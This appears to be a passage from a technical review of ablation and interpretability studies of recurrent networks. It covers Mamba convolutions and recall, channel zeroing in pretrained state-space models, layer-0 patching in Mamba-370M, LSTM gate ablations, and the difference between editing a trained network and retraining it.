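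Differences in training are the most likely explanation. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba succeeds only in a narrow range of learning rates, so a coarse search can miss that range and make a capable network look incapable. They also trained for 50 epochs instead of 16, tested much wider models, and gave the models several answers to learn from in each text. Arora and colleagues did search over learning rates, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, a single success is enough to show that recall is possible without a convolution, even if other networks fail, since those failures may only reflect poor training.

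A layer without a convolution can still link two neighbouring tokens. Its step size at the value scales what it stored at the key, so the result depends on both tokens. But that step size also scales all the older content, which may make this solution hard to learn. The patches to the intact models still show where those models move the key.

Later work on language modelling supports the weaker claim that convolutions help. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that removing them from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models with 300 million parameters raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) started from plain linear attention and added Mamba-2's components one at a time. The convolution brought the second-largest improvement, and a convolution of width 2 was enough to get most of it.

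### Ablating channels in pretrained models

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, looked for similar behaviour in pretrained language models. They repeated one token among random ones and measured the probability of the tokens that had followed it earlier. Using gradients, they estimated how much each channel of the recurrent blocks' output contributed to this probability. They then set the top-ranked channels to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random channels. The table shows how far the probability fell, with a minus sign for a rise:

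| Model | Share of channels zeroed | Top-ranked channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% |
| | 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% |
| | 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| | 5% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| | 10% | 90.4% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17.2% | 9.6% |
| | 5% | 68.2% | 43.2% |
| | 10% | 96.9% | 58.9% |

Bajaj and colleagues found that zeroing the top-ranked 5% or 10% of channels did more harm than zeroing the same number of random ones in all three models. At 1%, zeroing random channels did more harm in two of the three, so a study that tested only 1% could have reported the opposite result. The top-ranked channels were likely to have a somewhat larger effect anyway, because the ranking and the test used the same probability.

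These ablations can't show whether Mamba uses induction. They change a block's output, so they would damage recall whether the block had linked the tokens in its convolution, in its state or not at all. Bajaj and colleagues call the channels functionally analogous to induction heads, the attention heads that carry out induction in a transformer, but explicitly don't claim a one-to-one equivalence.

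### Is layer 0 of Mamba-370M essential?

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made three edits to layer 0 on their name-completion task. Two of the edits suggest that the layer is essential, and one suggests that it usually isn't:

| Edit to layer 0 | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| output, at every token | zero | the model can't do the task |
| input, at one token | value from a corrupted prompt | one of the two layers with the largest effects |
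| input to the convolution, at every token | values from a corrupted prompt | the model can usually tolerate it |

The third edit was part of a search for the layers that have to move information between tokens. To block both the convolution and the recurrence that follows it, the researchers fed corrupted values into the convolutions of all 48 layers. They then restored whichever layer improved accuracy most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran the search separately for each sentence template and type of corruption. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them.

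Ensign and Garriga-Alonso infer that layer 0 mostly processes each token in place. Zeroing its output removes this processing and everything else from layer 0 that later layers were trained to use. The network they pruned to about 85% accuracy fits this inference, because its layer 0 receives all five names in the prompt and passes them to most of the layers up to layer 40.

The edit to the convolution doesn't cleanly separate the two functions, though, because it also corrupts what the main branch computes about each token itself. Only the skip gate still receives the original input. So in most cases the model doesn't need anything specific to the original names from layer 0's main branch, whether or not it involves other tokens. But the two prompts share most of their words, and the edit preserves any exchange between tokens that is the same in both, as the researchers acknowledge. As with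 deleted and random writes, the replacement value determines what the experiment removes.

The two experiments also used different measures. The input-patching experiment measured the difference between the logits of two names, which can shrink a great deal while the correct name still has the higher logit. The search measured accuracy, which changes only when another name's logit overtakes the correct name's.

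The results are therefore compatible, because layer 0 can be essential to the model without being essential for moving names between tokens. A more direct test would run layer 0 on each token without the earlier ones and insert those outputs into the normal run. If the model still answered correctly, it would need layer 0 only to process each token separately, at least for these prompts. Every name in them is a single token, so the study can't show whether layer 0 helps to assemble longer names, as researchers suspect the first layer does in transformers.

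### Which LSTM gate matters most?

When LSTMs were the standard tool for sequences, several teams removed parts of them to find out which were necessary. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, fixed one gate at a time to 1 and trained the network from scratch. They tested each variant on speech, handwriting and predicting notes in Bach chorales. They searched over training settings separately for each variant, with 5,400 runs in total.

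Holding the forget gate constant hurt performance on all three tasks. Doing the same to the input or output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but made no significant difference on music.

Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, also retrained LSTMs, removing one gate at a time. The first three columns give percentage accuracy in predicting the next symbol or word. The last column gives perplexity (lower is better) for larger language models trained with dropout, which randomly silences units during training to reduce overfitting.

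| Network | Arithmetic | XML | Language | Language, larger models with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 8.9 | 81.4 |
| No forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 8.8 | 100.8 |
| No input gate | 75.1 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 85.1 |
| No output gate | 86.7 | 42.1 | 8.9 | 82.3 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues conclude that the forget gate matters most, except in language modelling. The results in the third column support this exception, but those in the last column contradict it, because removing the forget gate did far more damage than removing either of the other gates. The exception seems to depend on the model's size and training, not on language itself.

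van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, went further and kept only the forget gate. Their network scored higher than the full LSTM on recognizing handwritten digits pixel by pixel (99.0% against 98.5%), on the same digits with the pixels shuffled (92.5% against 91.0%), and on classifying heartbeats (89.4% against 87.4%). This seems to contradict the finding that input and output gates are important for some tasks. But the basic form of the network is

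$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = c_t$$

where $g_t$ is the candidate content. The forget gate now also controls writing, so the network has lost its *separate* input gate but not its control over what it writes. (The version they tested writes slightly more than this.) Greff and colleagues' "no input gate" is a different change, because the network then writes every candidate at full strength. With a forget gate of 0.99 and a constant candidate of 1, their cell would climb towards 100, whereas the cell in the formula above would never exceed 1.

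Greff and colleagues also tested this kind of coupling, and it made no significant difference on any task. Their results on the input gate are therefore consistent with those from the one-gate network. Coupling may also explain why the one-gate network works without the tanh in the readout, which Greff and colleagues found essential in the ordinary LSTM. They suggest that this tanh protects the network from a cell that grows without limit, and a coupled cell can't grow that way.

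The evidence on the output gate is less clear, because the one-gate network did well without it on different tasks from those where Greff and colleagues found it important. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby themselves expect the full LSTM to be better at predicting the next word.

The starting values of the gates also affect the comparison. With the usual initialization, the forget gate starts at about 0.73, so only 4% of a memory survives ten steps. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby instead initialized the gates to cover a range of timescales, so the slowest cells keep at least 97% after twenty steps. They initialized the full LSTM the same way, which stopped it from failing outright on the unshuffled digits but lowered its best accuracy. The one-gate network's small lead there may therefore partly reflect the initialization. Jozefowicz and colleagues similarly warn that a badly initialized forget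 gate can make an LSTM look incapable of learning long dependencies.

In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept the gates but made the candidate $g$ depend only on the current input, not on the previous output. Each term in the unrolled cell's sum of writes therefore takes its content from a single token, and earlier tokens can affect it only through the gates.

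These networks performed as well as an LSTM in most settings. Levy and colleagues take this as strong evidence that gates do much more than make training easier. They don't rank the gates, so their result doesn't conflict with any of the others.

More recent evidence from a different kind of layer is consistent with the forget gate being important. In *2Mamba2Furious*, decay was the only component of Mamba-2 that improved linear attention more than the convolution did.

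### Retraining a network or editing it

The LSTM studies all trained new networks, so they asked whether a network can do without a gate. An edit to a trained network asks whether *this* network uses it. Let $L(\theta)$ be the full network's error on its training data with weights $\theta$, let $L_0(\theta)$ be its error with the gate fixed, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights after normal training. The two kinds of damage are

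$$D_{\text{edit}} = L_0(\theta^*) - L(\theta^*), \qquad D_{\text{retrain}} = \min_\theta L_0(\theta) - L(\theta^*)$$

The minimum of $L_0$ can't be larger than $L_0(\theta^*)$, so ideal retraining never does more damage than the edit. If an edit is harmless, the edited network proves that a good network without the gate exists. If retraining does more damage than the edit on the same data, training has failed to find a solution that we know exists.

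A trained network can rely on a mechanism even if a network retrained without it performs just as well. Suppose an LSTM clears a stored value of 1 at the end of each sentence by closing its forget gate. Fixing that gate at 1 in the trained network leaves the old value in the cell, where it can interfere with the next sentence. A network retrained with the gate fixed at 1 could learn to clear the cell by writing −1 instead. Retraining would then show no loss in performance, although the original network used the gate at the end of every sentence and editing it would do harm.

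Studies of the output gate have produced very different results. Removing it before training lowered the accuracy of Jozefowicz and colleagues' LSTM on arithmetic by only 2.5 percentage points, but closing it just once in Kavuncu and Hafez's trained network ruined the later output. The studies differ in whether the network was trained without the gate, but they also used different networks and tasks. The changes themselves were different too, because removing the gate leaves it permanently open, while Kavuncu and Hafez shut it.

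An experimenter could separate these causes within one network by fixing the gate at 1 after training, measuring the error immediately, and then continuing to train with the gate still fixed. The immediate rise in error would show how much the network depended on varying that gate, and any later recovery would show how well it could learn to work without that variation.
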